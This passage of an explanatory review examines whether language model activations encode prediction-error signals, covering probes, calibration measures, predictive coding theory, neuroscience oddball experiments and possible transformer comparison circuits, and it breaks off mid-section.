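# Prediction-error signals in language model activations and whether they track the model's uncertainty

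## Language model activations, probes and measures of uncertainty

At every point in a text, a large language model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. After *The baker bakes*, a well-trained model gives *bread* a high probability and *sunlight* a very low one. If the next word is *sunlight*, the difference between that word and the model's prediction is a prediction error. Such errors are central to predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which higher levels predict the activity of lower levels, and lower levels send up only the part that was not predicted.

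Does a language model represent prediction error in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text? If so, does the error arise through the hierarchy of predictions and remainders that predictive coding describes? A model without such a hierarchy could still register that *sunlight* was an odd word, because odd words are a clue to the kind of text it is processing. Testing whether an error signal also reflects the model's uncertainty requires comparing the signal with the probabilities the model outputs, or with how often its answers are right.

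### Inside a transformer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Baker* may be one token, while a rare word such as *photoperiodism* may take several. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model holds a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as the shared channel through which the parts of the network communicate. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream h after layer ℓ is

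h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ)

The feed-forward part processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights only to the current token and those before it, then adds a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain.

Because of that restriction, an error signal can appear only from the position of *sunlight* onward, where the network can combine the actual word with information about what it had predicted. At the position of *bakes*, the activations can contain an expectation about the next word, but not the fact that it is *sunlight*. A researcher who uses activations at *bakes* to predict how surprising the next word will be is therefore measuring how hard that word is to guess, rather than a prediction error.

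After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by its output matrix and converts the result into a probability for each possible next token (the next-token distribution). The distribution can therefore be calculated from the final residual stream and that matrix, so finding the model's output uncertainty in its final layer is to be expected. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that different residual streams can produce the same distribution, so the activations may contain information that the output probabilities do not show.

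The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's activations, which gives the next-token distribution the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Middle layers may represent information differently from the last layer, so these early predictions can be misleading. The tuned lens, a later variant, learns a correction for each layer.

### Surprise, entropy and confidence

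Suppose a toy model has only five possible next tokens after *The baker bakes*. A real model has a vocabulary of many thousands, and would give *sunlight* a far lower probability than it has here.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise if it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| bread | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cakes | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| pies | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| rolls | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| sunlight | 1/16 | 4 bits |

Surprise, or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In base 2 it is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Surprise expresses a prediction error as a single number, but a prediction error can also be a vector, such as the difference between a predicted activation and the actual one.

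Entropy is the surprise the model expects on average, before the token arrives. Each surprise counts in proportion to its probability:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/16 × 4 = 1.875 bits

This figure is the same whether *bread* or *sunlight* follows. In another context, the model spreads its probability evenly over sixteen tokens, so the entropy is 4 bits and whichever token follows has a surprise of 4 bits, the same as *sunlight*. An internal signal with the same strength in both cases may be tracking surprise. If the signal is weaker before *sunlight* than in the evenly spread context, it is more likely to be tracking entropy.

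Confidence is the probability a model assigns, openly or internally, to its answer being correct. It differs from entropy because an answer is usually more than one token and can take several forms. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer but split the next-token probability between them. Conversely, a model's sampled answers can agree with one another and be wrong, as in a mathematics question that Liang and colleagues describe. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, which has no correct value to check against, whereas confidence can be checked against whether the answer is right.

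Researchers estimate a language model's confidence in several ways. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares measures including token probabilities, a number the model states when asked, verbal expressions of certainty, and agreement among repeated answers. Researchers can also estimate confidence from the model's activations, which requires a probe.

### How a probe works

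A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations of a larger one. The larger model stays fixed. To build a probe for surprise, one would run a model over a collection of texts, record the residual stream at one layer for every token, and calculate each token's surprise from the output probabilities. Fitting the probe means finding a list of weights w and a constant b such that

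estimated surprise = w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true values. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the estimate rises as the residual stream moves along it. For a yes-or-no property the probe outputs a probability instead. A still simpler method takes the average activation for each of the two classes and uses the difference between the averages as the direction.

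A probe must be scored on texts that were not used to fit it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer on 80 per cent of the data and tests it on the other 20 per cent. Choosing the best layer also needs separate data, because a layer picked for its test score will look better than it is. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three sets of data, for fitting, for choosing the layer and for testing. For a numerical target such as surprise, a common score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's estimates account for.

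Probes can be very accurate, but their results depend heavily on the set-up. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to tell true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. When Ribeiro and colleagues varied how they extracted a direction for the correctness of computer code, the best prompt wording and the best token position to read differed between the two benchmarks.

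A probe may also score well by using something that is only correlated with its target. Rare words are more surprising on average, so a probe could estimate surprise fairly well from word frequency alone, without any trace of a comparison between prediction and outcome. To check for this, researchers need to compare the probe with a baseline that has only the word's frequency. The control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, checks for memorisation rather than reliance on frequency. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's own capacity to memorise may explain the result.

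A linear probe's failure is also inconclusive, because the activations may contain the information in a form the probe wasn't trained to find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. In other cases the information is present but not along a straight direction. For one reasoning model in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a nonlinear probe predicted the model's success clearly better than a linear one.

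### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of two measures researchers commonly use to compare a signal with the model's actual mistakes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers first reverse the sign of signals such as entropy, because high values should go with mistakes.

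Expected calibration error measures whether the scores are correct as probabilities. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Take ten answers, five right and five wrong:

| Bin | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
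|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.946 | 0.80 | 0.146 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.87, 0.85, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.850 | 0.20 | 0.650 |

There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 24 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96. In the remaining pair, the right answer scores 0.88 and the wrong one 0.91. Yet the expected calibration error is very bad, at about 0.40. In one group of answers, the model is 85 per cent confident on average, but only one in five is right.

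Halving all ten scores leaves their order and the AUROC unchanged but reduces the calibration error to about 0.05. Scoring every answer 0.5 would reduce the calibration error to zero, since half the answers are right, but the scores would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The pattern in the table occurs in practice. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the confidence of models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families separated right from wrong answers well, but their calibration error was high. Much of the literature would not detect this, because many papers report only ranking measures such as AUROC. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers and found that 146 tested uncertainty scores against correctness, 81 of them with ranking measures alone. Ranking measures are a reasonable choice for signals such as entropy in bits or the strength of an activation, which are not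 probabilities and have no calibration error until someone converts them into probabilities. A high AUROC for such a signal is evidence that the signal is higher when the model is more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to be wrong.

### From presence to use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The researcher adds the probe, and nothing in the model need correspond to it. Lee and colleagues separate the question of presence from that of use by distinguishing the formation of a representation (the path from input to activation) from its use (the path from activation to output).

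Testing for use takes an intervention, a change to the activations during a run. One kind removes the direction w that a probe has found:

new h = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

The model then continues from the altered vector, and the researcher measures the effect on its output. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues, who developed this test in 2021, concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task. Another method, activation patching, copies part of the activations from one input into the run on a second input to see whether the output shifts accordingly. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

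Interventions can also be hard to interpret. If the output stays the same after information is removed, the model may still have used that information and had a second copy elsewhere. If the output changes, the edit may have disturbed other information that shares the direction. Evidence for a supposed error signal would therefore be convincing if weakening the signal at *sunlight* changed how the model treats the unexpected word but mostly did not affect how it treats ordinary words.

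Some interventions act on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. However, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which probes trained on such features did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

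Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used these features to analyse a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6 per cent, though it shifted the probe's reading more, and removing 16 random features flipped 1 per cent. Part of the gap between the first two groups arose because the researchers had selected the shared features for their influence on the same answers they then measured. When they selected features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, removing the shared features flipped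 12 per cent of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent, while random features still flipped 1 per cent.

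## What predictive coding claims and what it predicts

Predictive coding began as an attempt to explain why some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line inside the small region of the visual field they cover, but weakly or not at all when the line extends beyond it. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that these cells signal prediction errors. A short stretch of line in a natural image is usually part of a longer one. A higher brain area, which receives input from a wider region, can therefore predict the middle of a long line from its surroundings, leaving almost no error. When a short line appears alone, this prediction fails and the error is large.

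Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, developed the proposal into a general theory of sensory cortex. Both versions divide the cortex into levels. The lowest level holds the sensory input, and each level above it holds an estimate of what is producing the activity below, from edges up to whole objects. Processing then runs in a cycle:

1. Each level sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below.
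2. Error units in the lower level subtract that prediction from the actual activity.
3. The error travels up and changes the higher level's estimate in the direction that would have made the prediction better.
4. The new estimate produces a new prediction, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing.

All levels do this at the same time. In Friston's version, each level has representational units, which hold the estimate, and error units. A single prediction can describe just one aspect of a scene. Shipp's *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* gives the examples of three-dimensional layout, the interplay of lighting and surface colour, and the future path of a moving object.

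### The energy and the update

Write x(ℓ) for the activity of level ℓ, with level 0 as the input, and g for the function that turns one level's estimate into a prediction of the level below. The prediction error at level ℓ is

ε(ℓ) = x(ℓ) − g(x(ℓ+1))

The network changes its estimates so as to reduce a single quantity, the energy, which is half the sum of all the squared errors:

E = ½ ( |ε(0)|² + |ε(1)|² + |ε(2)|² + … )

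Potter and Rhodes (2026), in *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding*, derive this formula from the variational free energy, a more general statistical quantity. They assume that the noise follows a bell curve and that the network keeps a single best estimate of each value instead of a spread of possible ones.

Each estimate affects two of the errors. It is the activity that the level above tries to predict, and it is also the source of the prediction for the level below. Stenlund (2025), in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning*, derives the update by following the slope of the energy downhill. If the prediction is a simple matrix product, W(ℓ) x(ℓ+1), the result is

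new x(ℓ) = x(ℓ) + η [ W(ℓ−1)ᵀ ε(ℓ−1) − ε(ℓ) ]

η is a small step size, and the raised T means the error passes through the prediction weights in reverse. The error from below pushes the estimate towards a better explanation of the lower level's activity, while the level's own error pulls it back towards the prediction from the level above. The top level has nothing above it, so only the error from below changes its estimate.

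Learning uses the same errors but happens more slowly. Once the estimates have settled, each connection weight changes in proportion to the product of the error at its lower end and the activity at its upper end. Machine-learning researchers study this rule as an alternative to backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. How a network learned its weights is a separate question from whether it computes prediction errors when it processes an input.

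Rao and Ballard's simulations used still images, in which the surroundings of a point predict the point, whereas text arrives in sequence. In the temporal version that Potter and Rhodes describe, the network predicts its current state from its previous state and current input. The energy at each moment combines the error in that prediction with the error in predicting the observed target.

### Precision, with a worked example

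The energy above counts every error equally, which is a poor rule when some signals are noisier than others. Friston's version divides each squared error by its expected variance. The inverse of that variance is the precision, so precise errors count for more. For single numbers, the energy becomes

E = ½ Σ [ ε² / σ² + ln σ² ]

The logarithm prevents the network from lowering its energy by treating every signal as extremely noisy. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) shows that the network can also learn the variances. On average, a variance stops changing when it equals the network's mean squared error.

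Bogacz's tutorial uses an animal that judges the size of a food item from a noisy light receptor. Take a simpler case in which the eye reports size directly. From experience, the animal expects a berry to be 6 millimetres wide, with a variance of 4. Its eye reports 10 millimetres, with a variance of 1. The estimate x changes in proportion to the difference between two precision-weighted errors:

(10 − x) / 1 − (x − 6) / 4

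The estimate starts at the expected value of 6. With a step size of 0.4 it moves as follows.

| Step | Estimate | Weighted error from the eye | Weighted error from the prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Settled | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

At 9.2 the two weighted errors are equal and pull in opposite directions, so the estimate stops changing. It lies four times closer to the observation than to the prior expectation, because the observation is four times as precise. The errors have shrunk but haven't disappeared, so a settled network can still carry an error signal when its input is surprising.

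If the eye were as unreliable as the prior, with a variance of 4, the raw difference would still be 4 millimetres, but the eye's first weighted error would be 1 instead of 4. The estimate would settle at 8 millimetres, where both weighted errors would be 0.5.

Even in this small example, prediction error and uncertainty are different quantities. Suppose the eye's measurement is 14 millimetres, with its original variance of 1. The estimate settles at 12.4 and both weighted errors double to 1.6. The statistical uncertainty about the berry's size stays the same, because in this model it depends only on the two variances. No unit in the network represents that uncertainty, since the network computes only the most likely size.

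Published versions also differ in how they scale the error. Bogacz's error units divide it by the variance, whereas Friston's divide it by the standard deviation. The estimate settles at the same value either way, but in Friston's version the two final errors would be 0.8 and 1.6. An experimenter who measures the strength of an error signal therefore needs to say which version they are testing.

### Six signatures

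The equations imply six patterns that researchers can look for in neurons or in the activations of an artificial network.

An error unit's response should grow with the gap between prediction and outcome. A test of this *mismatch scaling* has to keep the stimulus the same and vary only how strongly the subject expects it, because a loud or unusual sound may cause a strong response for other reasons. *Fast frequency modulation is encoded according to the listener expectations* reports such a test in people who heard rapid pitch sweeps during brain scans. If neurons in the auditory pathway only adapt to a repeated sweep, their response should recover by the same amount whenever a different sweep occurs, regardless of its position in the sequence. If they encode prediction error, the response should depend on how strongly the listener expected a change at that point. The responses followed expectation,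 even in relay stations below the cortex.

If a listener instead expects a tone and hears nothing, actual activity is zero and the error equals minus the prediction, so error units should produce an *omission response* to the silence. The pattern of that response should depend on which tone the listener expected. It would be evidence against predictive coding if there were no response, or if the response were the same for every expected tone. Text has no exact equivalent of this test, because some token always fills the next position.

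Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so they need another way to signal that predicted input did not arrive. In *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, Aizenbud, Audette and colleagues explain that a neuron with a high resting rate could signal this negative error by firing less. Neurons that are almost silent at rest would need two populations, one for more input than predicted and one for less. Activations in an artificial network can be negative, so a single direction could carry both kinds of error.

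*Subtraction* means that the signal sent upward should contain only what the higher level failed to predict. If expected content is as easy to read from that signal as unexpected content, that is evidence against the theory. Finding expected content elsewhere in the lower level is consistent with the theory, since representational units are supposed to hold it.

A drop in total activity is weak evidence that the brain subtracts predictions from its input. Friston cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in the primary visual cortex fell when scattered lines formed a recognisable shape, while activity in a higher, object-processing area rose. The higher area may have cancelled the input it predicted, leaving the unexpected content, or it may have suppressed only the activity that conflicted with its interpretation, leaving the expected content. Total activity falls in both cases. Friston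 argues that both mechanisms operate, the first in error units and the second in representational units. This makes the theory hard to refute with any measurement that averages over the two kinds of unit.

If the higher level supplies the prediction, removing that prediction should change the error below. Rao and Ballard's simulation clearly showed this *downward dependence*. Of 32 model error neurons, 28 responded much less to long lines than to short ones, but only 5 still did when Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback. Friston also cites experiments on anaesthetised monkeys in which researchers inactivated higher visual areas, and neurons in lower areas then responded more strongly to stimuli that extended into the area around their receptive fields. An error signal that stayed the same without the higher level's prediction would count against the hierarchical scheme, though the error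 could still come from another source.

Higher levels cover larger regions and longer stretches of time. Simple violations, such as a changed tone, should therefore first appear, or appear most strongly, at a different level from abstract ones, such as a break in the pattern of a whole sequence. The prediction of *level separation* would be wrong if both kinds arose at the same level with the same timing. But a violation detected at a high level should also affect the levels below it, because the higher level's mistaken prediction travels down and doesn't match the input there.

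*Precision weighting* means that the same raw error should have more effect when the signal is reliable. Aizenbud and colleagues note that several models implement it as a gain that multiplies the error. If an error had the same effect in reliable and noisy conditions, this part of the theory would be wrong, even if the error signal were real.

Many systems that register unexpected input would show mismatch scaling, even if they have no hierarchy of predictions. Subtraction and downward dependence are much more specific to predictive coding, so finding them in a language model would be stronger evidence for it.

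### The local-global oddball design

For decades, the standard test of prediction error was the oddball experiment. A subject hears the same tone repeatedly, then a different one. The different tone produces a larger brain response, including a component of the scalp recording called the mismatch negativity. But neurons also adapt, meaning they respond less to a repeated stimulus. A new tone activates neurons that haven't adapted, and these respond strongly even if the brain predicted nothing.

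The local-global design separates the two explanations by making a change predictable. *Predictive coding*, by Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos, describes a version with four-tone sequences. The subject hears AAAB many times and comes to expect the final B. The B is a local oddball because it breaks the run of As, but it is not surprising. Occasionally the experimenter plays AAAA instead. The final A is a global oddball because it violates the learned pattern, even though it repeats the tone before it.

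| Usual sequence | Sequence now played | Last item breaks the repetition | Last item violates the learned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAB | AAAB | yes | no |
| AAAB | AAAA | no | yes |
| AAAA | AAAA | no | no |
| AAAA | AAAB | yes | yes |

The responses should be large whenever the last item breaks the repetition if adaptation explains them, and whenever it violates the learned pattern if prediction error does. The comparison between the two AAAA rows is especially useful because all four tones are the same in both, and only the subject's expectation differs.

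### What the recordings show

Early results favoured predictive coding. Researchers found responses to both kinds of oddball across much of the cortex, in some studies as early as the primary sensory areas. They used functional MRI, scalp recordings and local field potentials, which are voltages measured inside the brain that combine activity from many neurons.

Recordings of spikes, the electrical pulses that individual neurons send to one another, gave different results. Gabhart and colleagues review experiments in which macaque monkeys heard the sequences while researchers recorded from a mid-level auditory area and from the frontal eye fields, part of the prefrontal cortex. Local oddballs increased firing in both areas, but global oddballs did not change the average firing in either. A decoder could identify global oddballs from the pattern of firing in the frontal area while the animals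 were awake, but never from the auditory area.

Experiments on vision had similar results. Researchers changed the position of an image in a learned sequence and recorded from two macaque visual areas, V1 and V4. The neurons fired just as much when the image appeared in its expected place as when it came too early or too late. Even in the prefrontal cortex, only about 2 per cent of individual neurons in one study and 9 per cent in another responded significantly to global oddballs. But in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, several groups have reported responses that do depend on prediction.

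In *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*, Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues recorded spikes throughout the visual hierarchy of mice and monkeys. Responses to local oddballs largely matched the predictions of predictive coding. Few neurons in the visual cortex responded to global oddballs, and the earliest and strongest responses to them came from prefrontal areas.

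These findings fit level separation but conflict with downward dependence. When the monkey expects B and hears A, a prefrontal cortex that has learned the pattern should send a prediction of B towards the auditory cortex, where error units should register the mismatch. The prefrontal cortex did carry information about the pattern, but the auditory neurons showed no corresponding error.

The anaesthetic propofol largely shuts down the prefrontal cortex but leaves the auditory cortex responsive to sound. Under propofol, the decoder could no longer identify global oddballs in the frontal area, although the lower firing rate there may be partly responsible. Local oddballs still produced responses in the auditory cortex, and some of these grew larger. Because these responses survive without predictions from the frontal cortex, they are poor evidence that such predictions produce them, and adaptation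 within the auditory system would be enough to explain them.

Predictive coding also holds that feedback reduces the activity that a higher area has predicted. Westerberg and Roelfsema (2025) argue in *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding* that interactions within and between cortical areas during perception and shifts of attention do not follow this pattern. They favour a group of alternative theories they call BELIEF. Their objection goes beyond the oddball experiments because it would stand even if someone found a global error signal in sensory neurons.

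### How defenders reply

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Functional MRI is too slow to separate a first response from later feedback, and like field potentials, it largely reflects the input an area receives. Gabhart and colleagues conclude that the imaging studies may have detected feedback arriving in sensory areas, while spikes show what those areas compute and send on. This explains why the two kinds of study differ, but the original theory still has a problem, because it predicts that arriving feedback should change the firing of error units.

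Averaging over a whole population might hide the activity of a small group of error neurons. Some evidence from mice supports this. Blocking one class of inhibitory neuron in V1 abolished the response to unexpected changes, as did suppressing V1's input from the prefrontal cortex. Another class of inhibitory neuron responded when an expected stimulus failed to appear. Gabhart and colleagues accept that predictive coding may exist in such cells, but they object that the signals appear too weak to drive the strong forward-moving errors the theory describes, and that many of the experiments used repetition to create the expectation, so adaptation could explain their results.

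Other theories have no dedicated error neurons. Aizenbud and colleagues describe models in which a neuron's branches, called dendrites, compare predictions with input. If these models are right, the brain could compute errors without any neurons firing in proportion to them, which would make spike recordings a much weaker test of predictive coding.

Attention could also matter. The monkeys in the experiments on auditory and early visual areas had no task to perform, so their brains may have given the errors little precision. Gabhart and colleagues answer that the prefrontal cortex learned the sequences anyway, and that attention usually changes responses in early visual areas by only about 5 to 23 per cent. But that range comes from ordinary visual responses, and attention might affect error units more. Gabhart and colleagues call for experiments that control attention directly.

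New experiments have also challenged the finding itself. *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1* (2026) describes recordings from mice that viewed sequences of five images. The researchers varied the identity and predictability of the images but kept the structure of the sequence constant, so they could measure the effects of local change, learned expectation and repetition separately. They report that learned expectations do affect V1. The objection about input applies to their evidence from field potentials, but not to their evidence from calcium imaging, which follows the activity of individual neurons.

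The type of prediction may matter as much as the type of recording. *Spatial predictive coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) points out that Rao and Ballard's theory was about spatial relationships, whereas researchers have interpreted much of the recent data as evidence about predictions over time. Drawing on experiments in mice, the paper explains responses to unexpected images with a spatial model. On that view, the absence of a response to an image shown out of order doesn't contradict the original theory, but it is evidence against the claim that the whole cortex uses one scheme for every kind of prediction.

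Gabhart and colleagues propose a replacement, predictive routing. Higher areas use slow rhythms, at 8 to 30 cycles per second, to suppress the sensory pathways that carry expected input. Unexpected input arrives in an unsuppressed pathway and causes a stronger response, without any neuron calculating the difference between prediction and outcome. Under predictive routing, a system can respond strongly to surprising input without containing error units, so anyone who finds such a response in a language model also has to consider this explanation.

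Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, tried to measure the field's support for three hypotheses: that predictions suppress activity, that errors travel forward, and that these signals occur throughout the cortex. Ten language models scored 31 papers for agreement with each hypothesis. Average scores were positive for all three but lower for global oddballs than for local ones. The hypothesis that errors travel forward had the largest drop, about 0.16 from an average of 0.51. The study by Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues differed most from the others. The positive averages are weak evidence about the brain, because the collection includes theoretical papers that helped to establish the hypotheses. The analysis is also not independent of the dispute, because Bastos co-wrote both it and the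 review that proposes predictive routing.

Critics of the theory, including Bastos and Westerberg, have joined dozens of other neuroscientists in planning a shared set of experiments, which Aizenbud and colleagues describe. The group intends to record neural activity in mice and primates when images break a learned sequence, fail to appear, or do not match the animal's movements. They want to find out whether responses to these violations share a mechanism, and other researchers will be able to test their models on the data.

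## Whether a transformer can carry out predictive coding

In predictive coding, a higher level sends its prediction down to a lower one. A standard transformer has no connection that runs this way. Picture the model as a grid, with the tokens from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. As Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain, information reaches each point only from lower layers, at the same position or further left. Writing h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t,

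h(ℓ, t) can depend on h(k, s) only if k < ℓ and s ≤ t

Layer 10 at *sunlight* can therefore use what layers 1 to 9 computed at *bakes*, but nothing from layer 20 at *bakes*, even if the model finished that computation before *sunlight* arrived.

Mozer and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a story about Fred, who takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Other researchers found that Google's Gemma-2-9B represented the word *bank* ambiguously in its shallow layers and settled on the river bank only in deeper ones. If a model settles on a meaning in layer 6, layers 1 to 5 cannot use that meaning at any later token. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank and then answered that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but their layers are still connected in the same way.

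A transformer's upper layers can pass information back to its lowest layers only through the text the model generates, because each generated token becomes the next input. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, relies on this. But a generated token is a poor substitute for a top-down prediction. If the model samples *bread*, the lowest layer at the next position receives *bread* but not the probability of 1/4 that the model gave *cakes*. The token is also the input, so the lower layers have nothing separate to compare it with. This route is missing when the model reads text written by someone else.

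Some experimental designs add the missing feedback from deep to shallow layers. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) lists Feedback Transformers, Staircase Attention and TransformerFAM among earlier models with feedback. However, Mozer and colleagues explain that a model with full feedback of this kind cannot process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

These limits apply to layers, and a layer need not correspond to a level in a predictive hierarchy. Any loop that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a network without loops by copying its units for each step. A transformer could, for example, estimate the topic of a sentence in layer 10, use it to predict word-level content in layer 11, and subtract that prediction from the actual content in layer 12. The prediction would run from abstract to concrete while information moved forward through the layers. Each further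 round of settling would use more of the model's layers.

### Comparing a prediction with the next token

A transformer can also compare tokens with the predictions it made one position earlier. Suppose that by layer 20 the residual stream at *bakes* contains a prediction p of the next token. The comparison could then work as follows:

1. *Sunlight* enters at the bottom of the next position, and its identity, x, stays in the residual stream as the layers add to it.
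2. An attention head in layer 21 gives most of its weight to the previous position and copies p from there with the sign reversed.
3. The head adds −p to the residual stream. If x and p use the same directions, those directions now contain x − p.
4. A feed-forward layer converts this vector into a single number, which later layers can use.

For the toy model with five possible next tokens, the error vectors would be:

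| Token | Predicted probability | Error if *bread* arrives | Error if *sunlight* arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| cakes | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| pies | 1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| rolls | 1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| sunlight | 1/16 | −1/16 | +15/16 |

The error vector has a length of 0.58 for *bread* and 1.10 for *sunlight*. Its one positive entry is 1 minus the probability of the token that arrived, which is enough to calculate the surprise. For *sunlight* the entry is 15/16, so the surprise is −log₂(1 − 15/16) = 4 bits. A real model would need extra steps, because its middle layers hold unnormalised scores instead of probabilities, and it may use different directions for input and output tokens.

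A second version of the circuit uses attention instead of subtraction to compare the prediction with the token. An attention head weights each position available to it by how well that position's key matches a query computed at the current position. If the query represents the token that arrived and the key represents the earlier prediction, the strength of the match measures how well the two agree. An article on introspection in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread speculates that such "concordance heads" could help a model tell whether it produced a piece of text itself or someone else inserted it. The article's experiments do suggest that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 use activations from earlier positions when they make this judgement.

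*Copy Suppression* (2023) analyses an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When the model is about to predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's probability. The head's weights favour this kind of match for about 96 per cent of the vocabulary. When the researchers removed everything the head did except this attention and suppression, about 77 per cent of its effect remained. The head compares a prediction with earlier tokens, before the next token arrives, so it cannot be computing a prediction error. But it shows that training can produce the kind of matching that a comparison circuit needs.

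A model could also produce a surprise signal without storing any prediction. At *sunlight*, the lower layers can use *The baker bakes* to calculate directly that the new word is unlikely. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a representation of how surprising the latest token was, but did not establish how it arises. Researchers could test whether the model compares the token with a stored prediction by replacing the prediction at *bakes* while leaving the words unchanged. If it does, the surprise signal at *sunlight* should change. The signal's depth also narrows the possibilities, because a head that uses the layer-20 prediction must be in layer 21 or higher. A surprise signal in layer 5 must therefore come from a prediction formed before layer 5 or from direct calculation.

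### Which signatures this circuit could produce

Of the six signatures, the comparison circuit could fully produce two.

| Signature | Possible? | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch scaling | Yes | The less probable the token was one position earlier, the larger the error |
| Omission response | Partly | Some token always arrives, but the error has negative entries for expected tokens that did not |
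| Subtraction | Partly | Some directions contain only the error, while the token's full content continues upward in others |
| Downward dependence | Not between layers | Removing the prediction at *bakes* changes the error at *sunlight*, but only in higher layers |
| Level separation | Partly | Abstract violations can appear in higher layers than simple ones, but cannot then affect lower layers |
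| Precision weighting | Yes | Later layers multiply the error by a factor that depends on how reliable the context is |

Subtraction is only partial because the content of *sunlight* stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it. Training could produce such a layer, but the architecture doesn't require one. In predictive coding, by contrast, the lower level sends up only the error.

The entry for level separation resembles the monkey recordings, in which prefrontal neurons carried information about violations of a learned pattern and auditory neurons did not. That result counts against predictive coding in the cortex, but it is unavoidable in a transformer, where a violation that only a deep layer can recognise never registers in a shallow one.

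### Errors across positions and across depth

The comparison circuit computes an error across positions: the model predicted one token and another arrived. Researchers also calculate a different quantity across depth, by predicting the activations of one layer from those of the layer below and keeping the remainder:

r(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ, t) − A(ℓ) h(ℓ−1, t)

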